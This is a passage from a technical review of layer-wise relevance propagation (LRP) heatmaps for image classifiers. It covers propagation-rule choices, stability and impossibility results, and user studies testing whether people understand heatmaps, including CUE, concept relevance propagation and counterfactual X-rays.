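| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | Nearly the same heatmap for different classes; little change after randomisation; a proof explains why |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 | Similar mixing on VGG-16 and ResNet-50; much structure survives randomisation on ViT-B/16 |
| Basic | No mixing, but noisy heatmaps |
| Epsilon | Some structure survives randomisation on VGG-16 |
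| Gamma in the convolutional layers, basic rule near the output | Structure survives on VGG-16, which Binder and colleagues consider partly legitimate |

The harm from the positive-only rule depends on the task. Böhle's group used the rule for its Alzheimer's heatmaps, and Sixt and colleagues think it may do little harm there, because small local features predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. The rule is riskier for a chest X-ray that shows both pneumonia and a tumour, because a doctor who asks what supports each diagnosis could get the same heatmap for both.

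### Small changes, network design and the choice of rule

A method that always marked the centre of the image would produce perfectly stable heatmaps, so stability alone does not show that a heatmap is faithful. The alpha-beta rule was the most stable of the LRP rules on the transformer, with a largest change of 0.166 after small alterations to the input, against 0.300 for the gamma rule and 0.456 for AttnLRP. Its heatmaps also changed least when the network was destroyed. Insensitivity may well explain both results. The order was reversed on pixel removal, with AttnLRP first and the alpha-beta rule last, so an engineer who picks the most stable LRP rule for this network gives up some faithfulness.

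The measurements don't show how often a heatmap changed because the network had switched to using different pixels. Testing for this takes another perturbation experiment on each altered photograph.

A network's design can leave patterns in a heatmap that are unrelated to the image's content, such as a grid along the borders between patches in an image transformer. Averaging the heatmaps of 50 transformed copies of the image removes the grid, but it raised the computing time per image from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds. With the alpha-beta rule, the averaged heatmaps placed slightly more relevance on the object but were less faithful by the pixel-removal test, scoring 7.72 instead of 6.97 (lower is better).

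*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the choice of rule for each layer as a design decision that researchers should justify. Applying two or three reasonable rules to the same image would at least show a user which red areas depend on the rule. If the red patch is on the lung under the gamma rule but on the tag under the epsilon rule, the engineer should run the covering experiment before showing either heatmap to a radiologist.

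### Retraining and impossibility proofs

Because of the Rashomon effect, retraining a network on new data can leave its accuracy unchanged but change which features it relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no method of ranking them, including LRP, can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon effect, and the paper includes a computer-checked version.

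Suppose the hospital in the pneumonia detector example prints a white border as well as the metal tag on every X-ray, so the tag and the border predict pneumonia equally well. One training run produces a network that relies on the tag, and another produces an equally accurate network that relies on the border. A faithful ranking puts the tag first for the first network and the border first for the second. A ranking that stays the same for both networks is therefore wrong about at least one of them, unless it ranks the tag and the border as tied, which makes it incomplete.

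Premise 3 therefore makes sense only for a fixed network. Retraining can change what a network relies on, and a correct heatmap would then change too. The four retinal networks, for example, shared a design and a task, but their heatmaps favoured different lesions.

A better-known impossibility result does not cover LRP as engineers normally use it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that certain methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to changes in a feature. The theorem applies to methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black image. LRP uses no baseline, and in a network with biases its pixel scores need not add up to any such difference. To find out how a model responds to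 changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it many times on altered inputs, which is good advice for LRP users too.

### Deliberate changes and what to report

Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately alter a model's heatmaps without changing its predictions. A regulator should therefore not treat a manufacturer's heatmaps as independent evidence, and would do better to compute its own on the network that the manufacturer sells.

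Most misleading heatmaps probably result from choices that researchers did not state. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of explanation methods to such choices, including modified propagation rules, and provides a reporting checklist. In pathology, Innani and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses LRP report the propagation rules and other implementation details, and test faithfulness by removing or restoring the highest-scoring regions. They also recommend showing at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together and describing where they disagree. They group LRP with the gradient-based methods.

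Pairing LRP with a perturbation method is especially useful for the alpha-beta rules. A perturbation method covers parts of an image and reruns the network. It uses no backward pass, so the mixing that Sixt and colleagues found can't affect it. If LRP marks the same region for pneumonia and for a tumour, but covering that region lowers only the pneumonia score, the disagreement reveals the fault. Comparing LRP with another backward method that uses similar rules could miss the fault, because both could produce the same wrong heatmap.

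Innani and colleagues suggest that a heatmap alone may be enough for low-risk uses, such as sorting slides before a pathologist sees them, but that high-risk uses should need several methods and tests across hospitals, because scanners and stains can change an explanation. Few pathology studies test whether marked regions affect the output, whether they match clinical concepts and whether the results hold at other hospitals. One obstacle is that LRP and other detailed methods often take hours on a single full-resolution slide.

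Naming the LRP rule takes almost no effort. Readers can tell that Sixt's proof applies to the heatmaps in the retinal study and Böhle's study of Alzheimer's disease only because both studies reported using the positive-only rule.

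## What it means to understand a heatmap, and how it is tested

Even a faithful heatmap helps only people who can read it. Premise 4 of the argument for LRP is that users read the heatmap correctly and form an accurate idea of how the network behaves. Researchers test this in several ways, and the same heatmap can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Legibility, readability and interpretability

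Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, divide understanding into three steps. They call their model CUE, for Cognitive Understanding of Explanations, and adapted it from research on how people read charts. The team works mainly at Fraunhofer HHI and includes two of the researchers who introduced LRP in 2015. In CUE, each step depends on a different property of the explanation:

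- Legibility is how clearly the reader can see the marks.
- Readability is how easily the reader can take in what the marks mean.
- Interpretability is how well the marks help the reader work out why the model produced its output. This is a narrower sense than in "interpretable model".

Together, the three make up understandability. How much a reader understands also depends on the display, the reader's goals, and what the reader knows about heatmaps and the subject.

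The paper's worked example is an LRP heatmap for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. Suppose an angler is holding the fish, and the network has learned to recognise tench partly by the fingers holding them, because anglers often photograph their catch this way. A faithful heatmap marks the fingers red and a patch of water blue, because the water counted against "tench".

A heatmap isn't legible if the software lays it over the photograph and the reader can't tell the heatmap's red on the fingers from the red of the jacket. Showing the heatmap beside the photograph would solve this.

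Blue means negative relevance in an LRP heatmap, so readability fails if the reader sees both patches clearly but thinks blue means "unimportant". This mistake is easy to make because heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients in a network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions, often use cold colours for low importance. A short legend might be enough to prevent it.

Interpretability fails if the reader sees the highlighted patches on a photo of a hand-held tench and knows the colour code, but can't tell whether the network responded to the fingers or to the edge of the fish beneath them. This reader can't predict what the network would output for a tench swimming alone in a lake, and better colours won't help. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study of LRP, points out that heatmaps can only mark features that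 belong to particular pixel regions.

CUE defines understandability as support for a "coherent mental model" of the system. In safety work, that model must also be correct. If the heatmap had wrongly marked the whole fish, a reader could complete all three steps easily and reach the coherent but false conclusion that the network recognises tench by their shape.

People can judge the same scores differently depending on how software draws them. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared Grad-CAM scores drawn as heatmaps, as contour lines or as masks that show or hide each pixel. Ninety people, 30 for each type of drawing, looked at nine versions per image and picked those that matched the object well. The type of drawing had no significant effect on its own, but as the scores fitted the object better, the number of versions people accepted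 rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps and another accepted three masks of the same scores.

People also accepted more versions in which the marks spilled over the object's edges than versions in which they missed part of it, an average of 3.6 out of nine compared with 2.4. A reader with this tendency might accept a red area that covered both the tench and the fingers without questioning why the fingers were included.

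### Liking, trusting and feeling sure

People can like a heatmap, trust the network behind it and feel sure they understand it, and still be wrong about what the network does. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2017 that LRP heatmaps "match human intuition", which is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible but doesn't show that people understand them.

Sometimes people prefer the explanation that helps them less. *Graphionale* (2026) compared diagrams of a language model's reasoning with text versions. The diagrams helped people correct errors on verbal problems, but people found them less satisfying than text. On visual puzzles, people found the diagrams more satisfying, although the diagrams made them worse at judging when to trust the model. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) compared three methods of explaining text classifiers, and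 the one with the lowest confidence ratings helped people most in predicting the classifier's output.

Trust is useful only when the model is trustworthy. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with a model that made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race or gender. The 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when a misleading explanation listed acceptable features instead, such as earlier imprisonment, than when they saw no explanation.

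Feeling sure is just as unreliable a guide. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people's predictions about a system became less accurate as noise increased, but the system felt no less predictable to them. The paper's tentative explanation is that people judging the sentiment of sentences had their own opinions about them, and mistook these for knowledge of the system. People may make the same mistake with photographs, since nearly everyone who sees a photograph of a tench already knows that it is a fish.

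### Five kinds of test

| Test | What participants do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating clarity | Score the heatmap for clarity, sufficiency or trust | People approve of the heatmap | Whether they understood it |
| Recognising the object | Name the object from the marked pixels alone | Those pixels are enough for a person to recognise it | Whether the network used them |
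| Forward prediction | Predict the network's output on a new input | People have learned something about how the network behaves | Whether they know the reason, and whether their knowledge extends to other kinds of input |
| Spotting a known shortcut | Say whether the network relies on, for example, a watermark | People can detect that shortcut | Whether they would notice one that nobody had planted |
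| Judging correctness | Say whether the network's output is right | The heatmap helps to tell right outputs from wrong ones | Whether people know why the network was right or wrong |

Ratings are easy to collect, but they can't show that someone has misunderstood a heatmap if the questions have no right answer. For example, in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether they trusted its classification.

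The recognition test does have right answers, but they are about what the picture shows. In the study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heatmap next to a masked version of the image and had to name the object. The researchers made sure that no competing method could win by revealing more of the image. Participants then saw the full image with its label and chose the clearest and most accurate explanations. They could do both tasks without knowing anything about how the network would behave on another image.

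Forward prediction comes closer to testing premise 4. Participants predict the network's output without seeing it. In an easier version, they see a heatmap for each new input, and in a harder one, they have to generalise from heatmaps of other inputs, as a safety engineer would.

In a shortcut test, the researchers usually know the answer because they created the fault. Labarta and colleagues describe a study in which Achtibat and colleagues trained one of two image classifiers to exploit the borders of images, then asked people whether this bias had affected a prediction. Asking about a specific bias gives participants a hint about what to look for, which a developer inspecting a new network doesn't have.

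Judging whether a network's output is correct is the test that most resembles a clinician's decision, although experimenters often simplify the task. In the 2024 study, Labarta and colleagues showed participants a photograph, its correct label and one explanation, then asked whether the network's hidden output matched the label. A clinician, by contrast, sees the network's output but does not know the correct diagnosis.

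### Why success on one test does not carry over

Suppose the network correctly outputs "tench" for the angler's photograph, and the LRP heatmap faithfully marks the fingers. The heatmap fails the recognition test, because people who see only the marked pixels will say "hand". It passes the test of whether people can spot shortcuts, because people looking for them will notice the fingers. When the test is to judge whether the output is correct, a careful reader may say it is wrong, because fingers are a poor reason to say "tench", and the researchers will count this as an error.

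Labarta and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2024 paper. Their example is a photograph of a horse that a classifier labelled correctly because of a photographer's tag in the corner. A participant who spotted the tag would probably conclude that the classifier had got the image wrong, and would then lose marks for understanding the explanation.

Two tests with the same instructions can require people to work out different things. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and sorted them by what people had to work out. In all three experiments by Colin and colleagues, participants had to predict the network's output. Heatmaps helped when the network had a bias and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but not when participants had to learn why it confused two species of fox. A likely reason is that the heatmaps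 looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong about the foxes. Someone who reported only the first experiment could claim that heatmaps make a network predictable.

Müller also found that heatmaps usually helped people with tasks about the network only when the network was wrong, whereas they helped with tasks about the image, such as diagnosing a disease, only when the network was right. So even if an experiment shows that heatmaps help people find a network's faults, a hospital can't infer that they will protect its doctors from wrong diagnoses.

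The choice of comparison can also make a test too easy. In one study Müller describes, participants chose among four predictions with generic names such as "class 1", each with its own heatmap. Only the heatmaps distinguished the options, so participants unsurprisingly did better than random guessing. A fairer test would compare them with people who see the network's output without a heatmap.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being able to predict an AI's output from being able to state the rule behind it. The 200 participants saw wavy curves, each with a hidden peak or valley that determined whether a simulated AI would answer A or B. For some participants, a heatmap marked the exact location of the peak or valley, while for others the mark overlapped the true location by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback,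 then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

Of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers. Only 12 of those 23 could say that the AI responded to local peaks and valleys. Nine described a wrong rule and two gave none. Some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the curves were abstract and their descriptions were short. But being able to predict a network's failures isn't enough for an investigator who has to write down why it failed.

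Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas. They had seen the marks and knew that they showed importance, but their descriptions did not include interpretation, the last of CUE's three steps. Many people also felt that they understood when their predictions suggested otherwise. The group with 55% overlap predicted 52.5% of the answers correctly, barely better than guessing, yet 37% of its members agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

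### The CUE experiment

Labarta and colleagues tested their model in March 2025 with 455 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, which for 55 of them was colour blindness. Each participant judged 16 pairs of an image and an explanation. All the explanations a participant saw came from one method, which was LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME. (LIME alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.)

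Every participant saw three colour maps. BWR runs from blue through white to red, and Coolwarm uses softer shades of blue and red. Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency, runs from dark blue to yellow. For each pair, participants judged whether the network's output was right and rated their confidence, effort and efficiency.

Participants judged 51.4% of the 16 outputs correctly on average, when guessing would give about 50%. Their mean confidence was 73%. If the researchers defined their other published averages as in the 2024 study, participants said "right" for 66.8% of the wrong outputs, almost as often as for the right ones (69.6%).

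Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without visual impairments under any colour map, but their ratings did. The next table shows the gap in each rating. A value of 0 means neither group tended to give better ratings, and 1 would mean every participant without an impairment gave a better rating than every participant with one.

| Colour map | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
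|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

People with impairments felt less confident and efficient, and reported more effort. The gaps were larger with Cividis than with BWR, even though Cividis is supposed to be more accessible. Labarta and colleagues conclude that colour maps affect how people experience a heatmap but not how well they perform.

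The comparison between colour maps is weaker than it looks because the published tests compare people with and without impairments under each map, rather than one map against another. The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are also far too large for gaps of this size among 455 people, so those results probably come from fewer participants than the paper states.

The experiment could hardly have refuted CUE, although Labarta and colleagues say that the results validate it. They used effort to measure legibility, confidence to measure readability and accuracy to measure interpretability. But confidence is a poor measure of whether people understood what the marks meant, since mean confidence was 73% even though answers were near random. And if poor legibility hinders the later steps, people who struggle to see the marks should make worse judgements. They didn't, but everyone was already close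 to guessing, so accuracy could not have fallen much. CUE's three steps are still a useful checklist for finding out why a reader misunderstood a heatmap.

The experiment provides even less evidence about LRP in particular, because the published averages pool all three methods. The 2024 study, with 139 participants recruited through a university's social media, reported results for each method separately. With LRP, people judged 58.3% of the outputs correctly. They recognised 74.8% of the right outputs but only 41.7% of the wrong ones, so LRP seems to have encouraged them to accept outputs more than it helped them find errors. They did better, at 69.8%, when they saw only the network's confidence scores for its top three classes, without a heatmap.

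LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME averaged about 57.7% in that study, well above the 51.4% in the 2025 paper. The difference may come from the participants, the images or the heatmaps. The 2025 paper suggests that its task design, heatmap display or explanation methods could have caused the poor results. It also acknowledges that it did not separate understandability from faithfulness, so unfaithful heatmaps may have caused some of the errors.

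### When user results and metrics disagree

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to rely on mathematical metrics instead. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these metrics give the same results as user studies. It compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, a method that passes only positive gradients back through the network. It did not include LRP, so it can't show where LRP would rank.

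The 166 participants in the analysis were mostly graduates in information and communication technology. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three images of one class with their heatmaps. They estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, then predicted which of six more images it would get right.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
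| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method scored best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over Guided Backpropagation was significant only for estimates of accuracy. The metrics, which covered faithfulness, stability, simplicity and overlap with the object, favoured Guided Backpropagation. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three methods. After the practice rounds, about 96% of participants said they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps, but even the best group got more than a third of its predictions wrong.

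With Grad-CAM and LIME, people estimated the network's accuracy better from heatmaps that changed more after small alterations to the image, even though such heatmaps score worse on a stability metric. This is weak evidence against stability, because the study covered only 12 classes and some may have been easier to judge.

Grad-CAM may also have led partly because its heatmaps were displayed in a way that was easier to read. Kares and colleagues laid them over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph behind LIME's heatmaps was faint and Guided Backpropagation's had none. Participants could always see the original image above the heatmap, but with Guided Backpropagation they had to match the two by eye.

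Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only where the heatmap's mark fell. People with fully correct heatmaps predicted 69.0% of the AI's answers. When the mark overlapped 85% with the correct one, they predicted 62.5%, but this drop was too uncertain to show whether the small error mattered. With 70% overlap, they predicted 54.4%, and reducing the overlap further, to 55%, made no meaningful difference.

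Faithfulness evidently matters to readers, but not every improvement in it will help them. An LRP rule that scores a few points higher on a pixel-removal test might not make them any better at predicting the network's behavior, and Baer and colleagues' overlap percentages can't be converted into scores on such a test. A manufacturer choosing between two propagation rules for a clinic would therefore have to test both with the people who will read the heatmaps.

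## Non-specialists: what controlled studies found

Few experiments have tested how well people without specialist training read LRP heatmaps, and most had no comparison group without heatmaps. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* is an exception. In it, Ahmed Alqaraawi, Martin Schuessler and colleagues, none of whom were among LRP's inventors, tested how well 64 people from technical backgrounds could predict a network's output.

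### Predicting what a network will detect

Participants looked at 14 photographs. For seven of them, they predicted whether a network would detect a cat, and for the other seven, whether it would detect a horse. With each photograph they saw 12 similar ones that the network had already processed. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three.

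Half the participants also saw an LRP heatmap next to each example. Nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph they were judging, so they had to learn from the examples what the network responded to. Independently of this, half the participants saw bar charts of the network's scores. Everyone earned £8, plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. Over 14 photographs, that is 8.5 correct predictions instead of 7.7. If heatmaps had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 22 (p = 0.045). The bar charts made no significant difference, and neither heatmaps nor bar charts changed how confident people felt.

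Even 60.7% is lower than the 71.4% someone would have scored by answering "yes" every time, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants could have picked up this strategy from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12.

People found the network's errors hardest to predict. Across all participants, predictions were correct for 46.9% of false alarms and 36.7% of missed animals, according to the paper's results section. Its conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the people who saw heatmaps. The arithmetic supports this reading, and if the two groups were the same size, the figures for people without heatmaps would be about 45% and 30%.

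| What the network did | Correct predictions with heatmaps | Correct predictions without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | about 80% | about 79% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 49% | about 45% |
| Missed the animal | 44% | about 30% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from photographs in which the network missed the animal. That is mildly encouraging for safety work, although people with heatmaps still answered correctly less than half the time on these photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about separate types of outcome, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal. The study also used only four photographs of each type of error.

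Participants predicted that the network would be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on 42.9% of the photographs. The researchers had deliberately included many photographs that it got wrong, so the participants' optimism might have been reasonable for an ordinary set.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of these were features a heatmap can mark, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline. Without heatmaps, the figure was 54.6%, and people mentioned colour and background more often.

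This shift in attention is useful only if the marked features are the ones that matter. A network might miss a horse because the whole photograph is dark, and a heatmap can't mark darkness as a region of pixels. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heatmaps may lead people to neglect such properties of the whole image, though their data don't establish this. They also found that when the network missed an animal, the heatmap usually marked very little, so people had few clues about why the network had failed.

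### Choosing which examples to show

The examples people see may matter more than the heatmaps on them. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) studied this with agents, which were programs that had learned to play a video game. A game contains too many moments for anyone to review, so software can summarise how an agent plays by picking out a few important ones. The researchers added LRP heatmaps to these summaries to show what the agent was attending to at each moment.

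People who saw important moments understood the agents significantly better than people who saw moments chosen at random. Adding heatmaps did not significantly improve performance in many cases, although some evidence suggested that they helped people identify the information an agent relied on. Tobias Huber had previously devised the variant of LRP that the team used, so the team had some reason to hope for a better result.

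The result fits the cat and horse experiment, where people learned more about which features the heatmaps marked than about what the network would do. It also suggests that an engineer with limited time to examine a system should choose cases carefully before adding heatmaps to them.

### Naming an object from its most relevant pixels

LRP did better in a guessing game from Fraunhofer HHI, described in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*. Karam Dawoud led the team, which included Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, who both helped develop LRP. Players had one minute to name the object in a picture that started almost black. Every four seconds, the software uncovered more pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The game used 102 photographs from 17 classes, such as bald eagles and school buses, and offered suggestions as players typed.

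The software took its scores from one of four sources: LRP, occlusion, ProtoPNet or maps made by people. ProtoPNet is a type of network that compares parts of an image with typical examples it has learned. The maps came from an earlier game in which people had marked the parts of each picture they thought most helpful for recognising the object. In all, 76 people registered and completed 3,836 rounds.

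| Source of the scores | Rounds in which players named the object | Average number of pixels uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| People | 81% | 3,007 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |

Players recognised objects about as well from the pixels LRP selected as from those people had chosen. They did three percentage points better with LRP's pixels, but this difference means little because the software could uncover a tenth of the picture for LRP even when the human map covered less. LRP's relevance scores correlated only weakly with the human maps, so players could evidently recognise the same object from rather different pixels.

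Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods offer people "a nearly equivalent depth of understanding". The game doesn't support this, because players never answered any questions about the network. A player who names a school bus after seeing a few yellow panels is using their own knowledge of school buses, and needn't know that a network was involved.

Players in this game could name the object correctly even if the network had learned nothing. Under the positive-only rule, heatmaps can keep their clear outlines after someone replaces many of the network's weights with random numbers. The software would then uncover the outline of the bus, and players would still name it. Players could also fail to name the object from a faithful heatmap, such as the one that marked the angler's fingers instead of the tench.

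The paper acknowledges two limitations. The software ignored negative relevance, so players never saw which pixels counted against a class. It also showed only about 10–15% of the pixels, which may have hidden evidence that the network relied on shortcuts.

Researchers still use recognition tests. In the 2026 study for *MorphoSHAP*, each participant named objects in 20 pictures, five for each of four methods, none of which was LRP. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a more demanding test with 200 participants from 21 countries. Every photograph contained at least two objects, and participants judged the heatmaps without knowing which text prompt had produced them. This tests whether a heatmap distinguishes one object from another. LRP heatmaps that are nearly identical for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" would do badly on it, but could do well in a game with one main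 object per picture.

### How concept relevance propagation splits a heatmap

An ordinary heatmap shows where a network found something relevant but not what it found there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) extended LRP to supply some of the missing information. Samek and Lapuschkin are again coauthors.

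Concept relevance propagation (CRP) relies on how image networks organise their units. The units in a convolutional layer form groups called channels, and all the units in a channel respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. For example, one channel might respond to fur.

LRP combines the relevance that flows through all the channels. CRP starts in the same way, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then continues down to the pixels. With the basic rule, the relevance that unit i receives from unit j becomes

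Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ

where δⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to the selected channel and 0 otherwise. The result is a separate heatmap for that channel, and its total relevance shows how much the channel contributed to the output.

The two-input network used earlier to explain LRP shows what this adds. Treat each hidden unit as a channel and apply the basic rule:

| Relevance that flows through | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
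|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h₂ only | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Both, as in ordinary LRP | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An ordinary heatmap shows only the last row, where the two contributions of x₂ cancel out. CRP shows them separately.

A reader still needs to know which pattern a channel responds to. Researchers often illustrate a channel with the images that activate it most strongly, but a channel can be strongly active without contributing to the output. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the most relevance, and mask everything except the relevant part. If the remaining parts all show fur, the channel probably responds to fur.

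In one example, a network identified a photograph of a bird as a northern flicker. The ordinary heatmap mainly marks the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape mattered. CRP separates the channels for red spots, black eyes and dots, and shows that the dotted texture of the plumage was the most relevant feature. Someone who saw only the ordinary heatmap would probably have named the head as most relevant.

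CRP still leaves much of the interpretation to people. The name "red spot" is the researchers' reading of the example images, and a channel may respond to several patterns or share one with other channels. In a photograph of a koala, the relevance of several channels falls on the animal's face, and the researchers can't tell what those channels do.

The number of channels is another difficulty. In one late layer of VGG-16, it takes an average of about 100 of the 512 channels to cover 95% of the positive relevance. However, switching off just the 20 most relevant channels reduced the network's confidence by 95%.

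### Spotting a black border

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP in September 2022 with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained two networks on photographs. For one network, they added a thick black border only to photographs from 30 randomly chosen classes, so the border was a useful shortcut. For the other, they added it to every photograph, so it gave no information about the class.

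To check that the shortcut had worked, the researchers cropped the border out of the photographs in the study. This reduced the first network's score by 31.2% on average and changed the second network's score by less than 2%. The experiment therefore had a correct answer based on the network's measured behaviour, which studies of heatmaps often lack.

Each participant saw 14 explanations from a single method, seven for each network, and judged whether the border had affected the output. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Integrated gradients, one of the methods compared, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

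| Method (25 people each) | Correct judgements | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

With CRP, people recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it had one and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. The corresponding rates for LRP, calculated from its accuracy and its F1 score of 61.6% (a measure that combines misses and false alarms), are about 70% and 44%. People with LRP heatmaps therefore thought the border had an influence in more than half of the cases where it had none.

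The heatmaps themselves may have caused some of these false alarms. The researchers noticed that heatmaps occasionally placed a lot of relevance on the border even for the network that ignored it, so a participant who read such a heatmap correctly would have given the wrong answer.

People's ratings of the methods were almost the reverse of how well they performed with them. They found LRP the clearest of the five methods and CRP the least clear, although CRP helped them far more than LRP did. They felt most confident with integrated gradients, although they performed barely better than chance with it. A hospital that chose a display by asking staff which was clearest could easily end up with one of the less useful ones.

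There are several reasons to be cautious about CRP's lead of 24 percentage points over LRP. People in the CRP group saw four separate heatmaps, each with example images and a suggested name for the pattern. Software generated the names, and the researchers edited them where they thought necessary. A name that mentioned a border or an edge would have given a strong hint, and the researchers didn't test the effect of the names separately. Participants also knew which shortcut to look for, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

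Even so, the gap is large enough to be good evidence that people can detect a known shortcut much better with the full CRP explanation than with an LRP heatmap alone. It is much weaker evidence that they would find a shortcut nobody had told them about.

### Counterfactual X-rays

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with a medical task to compare LRP and LIME with their own method, which produces counterfactual images. It redraws an X-ray so that the classifier changes its output, while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible. The redrawn lungs look clearer if the classifier labelled the original as pneumonia and cloudier if it labelled the original as healthy.

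The analysis covered 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person predicted a network's output for 12 chest X-rays, half of which the network had classified wrongly, and learned the actual output after each prediction. A slider faded the X-ray into either the counterfactual image or a version with a heatmap. Participants gave their own diagnosis before predicting the network's, because people in a pilot study had tended to project their own reasoning onto the AI.

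The table gives the advantage of counterfactual images over LRP as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Measure | Advantage over LRP (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Predicting the network's output | 1.47 |
| Describing what the network pays attention to | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.58 |

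People in the LRP group also reported feeling angrier and less relaxed. LIME did about as badly as LRP on prediction.

The descriptions show how people misread the heatmaps. The researchers had trained the network to separate clear lungs from cloudy ones, but people who saw heatmaps often named places in the body instead, such as the spine, the heart or the armpits. One wrote that "The Abdomen seems to be an area of focus". Clear and cloudy areas occur in the same parts of the lung, so people can learn little from a marked location about which one the network found.

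Mertes and colleagues gave full marks only to descriptions that mentioned cloudiness or clarity, because the training labels were about this. The counterfactual images support this choice, since changing the cloudiness usually changed the output. But the network may also have used other features, so a participant who said it used the armpits might have lost marks for a correct answer.

The prediction result is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. On the test images, 94.7% of the counterfactuals changed the network's output. A participant who moved the slider and saw the lungs become clearer could therefore infer that the network's output was "pneumonia" without understanding much else about the network. Participants who saw heatmaps had no such clue. This advantage would disappear in a clinic, because the doctor already sees the network's output. The better descriptions are more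 convincing evidence that counterfactual images taught people something.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether LRP helped, harmed or made no difference. The researchers had also built the winning method, and they point out that the task suited it because texture mattered more than location. Still, texture also matters more than location in many medical images, so the weakness the study found in heatmaps is relevant to the uses for which people recommend LRP.

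### Reported understanding of an image generator

Researchers have also begun to apply LRP to image generators. Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, built a website that shows how the words of a prompt influence a picture. Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Visitors can move through these steps and see which words and regions have the most relevance at each one.

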